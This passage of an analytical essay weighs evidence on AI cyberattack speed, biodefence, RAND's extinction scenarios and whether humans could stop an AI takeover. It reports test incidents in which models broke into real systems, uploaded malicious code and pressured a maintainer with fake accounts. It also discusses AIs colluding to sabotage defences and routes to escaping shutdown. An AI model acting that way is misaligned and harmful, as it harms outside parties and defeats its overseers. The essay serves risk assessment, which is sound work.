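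An invented example shows why speed matters. Suppose that half of the users who still lack a fix install it every 14 days. If attackers need 30 days to build an attack, about 23% of users are still exposed when it is ready, but if attackers need only six hours, about 99% are still exposed. Reducing that share to 23% would require half of the remaining users to install the fix every 2.8 hours.

Defenders can also protect systems before fixes are installed. In November 2026 OpenAI and Cisco launched Shirudo, a free tool for Linux. It uses AI-made shields to block attacks on a flaw without interrupting service, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026). If tools like this work widely, the time people take to install fixes will matter much less.

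In mid-2026, Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* argued that real-world harm had not yet caught up with AI's ability to find flaws, but raised the possibility that this "artificial buffer zone" was already ending. So the evidence up to late 2026 suggests that AI has made attacks much faster to prepare, but defenders have so far prevented a matching rise in damage.

### Does the delay before open models catch up protect anyone?

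Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. Any safeguards it has are also easy to remove. The open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has started to widen again. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, when they can use the best closed models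 before criminals have anything as good.

How much that time helps depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, one in four will still be open after a four-month delay and one in eight after a six-month delay. Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer think anyone can keep malicious actors from getting these abilities.

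The delay protects people from criminals with older models, but not from a takeover by the world's most capable AI. In a takeover, the attacker would be the newest model, and defenders might have to rely on older ones. A good record against criminals is therefore only indirect evidence that defenders could stop a takeover.

### When models entered real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings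 were real, and found no attempt to conceal their actions. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

In a separate test by AISI that July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

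These cases are strong evidence that AI can get past the ordinary defences of some real organisations. Without them, a sceptic could reasonably have doubted that success in AISI's simulated networks would carry over to real ones, because AISI acknowledges that its simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The cases provide less evidence about whether an AI could keep what it gained. AISI's testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, the targets had no particular reason to expect an attack, and no model gained lasting power over anything. To judge defence, investigators would need to record how long each intrusion went unnoticed, who noticed it and whether the AI could get back in. If a victim's own staff find and remove an intruder within an hour, that is evidence of effective defence, even though the intruder got in.

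### What would progress in biological defence look like?

The success of biological defence is harder to judge, because serious attacks are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence that defences work. Tests of AI models may not settle the matter either. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that current models already make biological weapons more likely, and that flawed safety assessments may give false reassurance. An expert roundtable summarised in *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Mount, 2026) also found bottlenecks in how people identify and understand these threats. But governments can measure the defences directly.

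| Defence | How it lowers the risk | Progress that people could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders and customers | Fewer people can obtain dangerous material | The share of authorised test orders that companies catch, and the share of the world market that screens at all |
| Laboratories monitor patients, wastewater and air for new diseases | Health services can respond sooner | Days from the start of a simulated outbreak to the alarm |
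| Governments stock good masks and owners filter the air in buildings | Fewer people catch the disease before a vaccine exists | The share of essential workers with a mask that fits, and of public buildings with clean air |
| Manufacturers prepare to make new vaccines quickly | Immunity spreads before the disease does | Days from identifying a pathogen to having enough doses for most people |

Small gains in speed can make a large difference. If infections double every four days, an alarm 20 days earlier means health services face one thirty-second as many cases. Vaccines are much slower. In the Covid-19 pandemic, regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

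In *My response to AI 2027*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) guesses that better air could cut transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the combined defences would reduce that to about one or fewer, and outbreaks would die out.

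These numbers depend heavily on how widely people adopt the measures. If half of all infections happened in places without better air, the factor of 4 would fall to 1.6 and the total to about 7. Measles would then still spread, though much more slowly. An attacker might also design a weapon that these measures don't stop. Even so, if a government reached such numbers in realistic exercises, that would be good evidence against the quickest routes to extinction.

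### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The American research organisation RAND studied those routes in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They were clearer than sceptics usually are about what would prove them wrong, because they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

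| Scenario | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI launches all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads | Probably not extinction | People are too numerous and spread out, and the fires would make less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs |
| AI spreads a combination of pathogens | A plausible extinction threat | It could kill nearly everyone, but would also have to reach communities that isolate themselves |
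| AI speeds up ordinary climate change | Not extinction | Survivors could move, to the poles if necessary |
| AI has industry make very powerful greenhouse gases | Could make the Earth uninhabitable | A few hundred megatons would be enough, but it would have to evade international monitoring |

The threshold for human extinction is very high. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A disease would have to kill 99.9999% of people to leave only about 8,000.

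The RAND team concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult but was not out of the question. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report treats the greenhouse gas scenario as a potential falsification of its hypothesis. The study is fair evidence against the idea that killing everyone would be easy, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that AI could never do it. A proponent can reply that a superintelligence might find a method that three people at RAND didn't think of, which is possible, but it is hard to count an unknown method as evidence.

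Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI's attempt to cause human extinction would fail if it lacked any of four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating once nobody was left to maintain it. Evaluators can test for the last three without knowing an AI's aims.

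### Killing everyone is much harder than taking control

Conquerors rarely have to kill most of the people they conquer. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) gives the example of the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The same proportion of today's world population, roughly one in 8,000, would be about a million people, far fewer than even the mildest of RAND's scenarios would kill. The Observatory adds that once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted.

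The example shows that resistance can collapse long before a population does, but it is weaker evidence about a permanent takeover. An invading army was already in the country when the bombing happened, and the occupation lasted only five years because powerful allies remained undefeated elsewhere. An AI seeking permanent power over the whole world, as in Carlsmith's definition, would have to leave no such allies undefeated.

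RAND's findings therefore count mainly against the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, and are only weak evidence against a takeover that leaves people alive.

### Power, chips and repair

AI needs constant electricity, spare parts within months and new chips within years, and people do nearly all of the work of supplying them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses an argument by the AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues that a superintelligence would recognize this dependence and try to preserve humanity, because it would need people much as people need the plants that make oxygen. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which would take a long time to build and would be easy to notice.

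The argument works well against sudden extinction, though an AI could keep running for some time without new chips. If a tenth of its chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, it would still have about 35% of them after ten years. It could use that time to automate the remaining work if it had enough robots and a power supply that needed little attention.

The argument is much weaker against takeover. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could get what it needed by making money on financial markets, impersonating people and breaking into computer systems. Most of these are ways of getting people to work for it. An AI that depended on people could therefore still rule them, but these examples don't show that it could manage without them.

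Partial automation would make it easier for an AI to control the people it depends on. If machines did 99% of the work needed to keep it running, it would have to pay, deceive or threaten only the people who did the remaining 1%. So the number of people an AI needs is a better measure of the obstacle to takeover than whether it needs any.

Several developments would show that this protection was ending:

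- A large data centre and its power station run for a year with no people on site, while robots do all the repairs.
- Robots make most of the parts for new robots and mend the old ones.
- A factory produces advanced chips without human staff, and so do the suppliers of its machines and chemicals.

Coinlive reports that Buterin has suggested an overall test, which is whether AI in robot bodies could carry on civilisation by itself if every human suddenly disappeared. Nothing close to this exists in December 2026, when robots are still being trialled for particular kinds of factory work. If none of the three developments had happened by 2040, an AI that killed everyone that year would almost certainly destroy itself too. This would be strong evidence that an AI that wanted to survive would not cause human extinction by then.

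### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the leading AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the AI enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly unchanged, even though medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings.

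He expects software to favour defenders in the end, because developers will be able to use AI to find flaws in their code before releasing it. This matches the bottom row of the earlier table. The scenario has a hundred million superintelligent copies working at thousands of times human speed. He argues that if they couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario supposes. He also wants people to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal only to them, to guard them against manipulation. It might be enough at first to protect politicians, officials and key programmers in this way.

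Buterin doesn't claim that people would win such a war cleanly. He argues that an AI that already held a strong position might not risk an attack that had a high chance of even partly failing. His case also depends on three conditions:

- Local authorities that the leading AI does not control run physical security.
- The AI cannot disable everyone's defences at once by hacking.
- It does not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

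Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in this ending nobody has learned how to make AI loyal to anyone, so there is no trustworthy AI to do the defending. In the same discussion, the researcher Abram Demski argued that the best AIs in the scenario are all allied with one another and would also be designing the defences. They could fail to produce any defence that threatened to stop the takeover, or build a poor version of it.

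Another researcher, Tom Davidson, thought people might catch this. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts kept finding good ideas that the AI had missed, that would be a reason for suspicion. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the omissions meant, since there is always an innocent explanation for not pursuing a particular project. Davidson's check is still worth trying now, because it will become less useful once AI has ideas that no expert can assess.

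They also disagreed about how large a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo feared that trustworthy AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose. Davidson replied that building factories and weapons takes years, so six months might not matter much. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier while AI was rapidly improving itself, and at least one of them had trustworthy AI, though he thought this unlikely. This comes close to a condition that would refute the takeover premise, and part of it is easy to observe. In November 2026 the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level on Epoch's index. We don't yet know whether they will stay level if progress gets much faster, or whether anyone can show that either company's AI is trustworthy.

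Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI always keeps up, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. He is right that societies often fail to prepare for foreseeable harms. Project Glasswing is a partial counterexample because defenders got the model before the public did, but it covered only a small group of companies.

### Can people stop a takeover at a checkpoint?

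Some sceptics argue that humanity would have several chances to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues set out five: people could decide not to build a dangerous superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, refuse to automate the whole economy, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction, or switch it off when it became a threat. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk from AI, though mainly from people misusing it.

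If people had an independent 50% chance of failing at each checkpoint, they would fail at all five only about 3% of the time. But the checkpoints are unlikely to be independent. People who trusted an AI too much, or feared losing to a rival country, might make the same mistake at every one. If there were a 20% chance that a shared cause like this made every checkpoint fail, the chance of failing at all five would rise to about 22%.

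Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints after someone has built a superintelligence would probably fail. It could hide copies of itself, break into weapons systems, or become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. Much of this follows from the definition of superintelligence, which covers planning and persuasion. That explains why proponents expect the checkpoints to fail, but it gives doubters no new evidence that such abilities would be enough to win.

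They find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in time and agree not to build it. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined. The incentives have changed somewhat since then. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies backed a call to slow down, but none of their companies has stopped. If governments agreed on limits, inspected data centres and halted a project that broke the rules, that would be good evidence that this checkpoint works, though not that people could defeat a superintelligence.

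### What record of defence would still count?

Proponents say that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Even if defenders stop 300 attacks out of 300, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as 1%, which is enough for an attacker that can keep trying.

But taking over the world would require much more than breaking into one system, and an attacker with a long plan has a similar problem, because a defender may need to notice it only once. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network has 32 steps. If defenders had an independent 10% chance of noticing each step, the attacker would get through unnoticed only about 3% of the time. If the chance were 1%, the attacker would get through unnoticed about 72% of the time. A takeover would probably take many more steps, so how often defenders notice an attack, and how well they respond, may matter more than whether they can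 keep every intruder out.

Success against today's systems also may not carry over to much stronger ones. Testers could examine this by setting the newest model against defenders whose AI was six months old, then a year old, then two years old, to find out how large a gap the defence survives. If defenders could cope with a two-year gap in 2028 and a three-year gap in 2030, that would be some reason to expect them to withstand a moderately superior attacker. If a six-month gap was always enough to beat them, Kokotajlo's fear would look well founded.

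Because defenders might rely on the same AI, the defending side should use models from a different developer and tools simple enough for people to check. Some trials should include a defending AI that the testers have secretly instructed to sabotage its own side. If people regularly caught the sabotage, Demski's objection would be much weaker.

The record would be strong if, in yearly trials from 2027 to 2031, attackers with a one-year head start did worse each year against realistic networks, and if criminals exploited fewer flaws worldwide even though their tools improved. The biological measures would also have to improve, and AI would still have to depend on large numbers of people for its power and chips. Someone 75% confident in the takeover premise might think this record is twice as likely if the premise is false as if it is true, which should lower their confidence to 60%.

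The same record would be stronger evidence against the premise if the attackers in those trials were already better than the best human experts at most cognitive work. A proponent could no longer say that the tested systems were too weak to be relevant, and might think the record only a fifth as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. Their confidence in the premise should then fall to about 38%.
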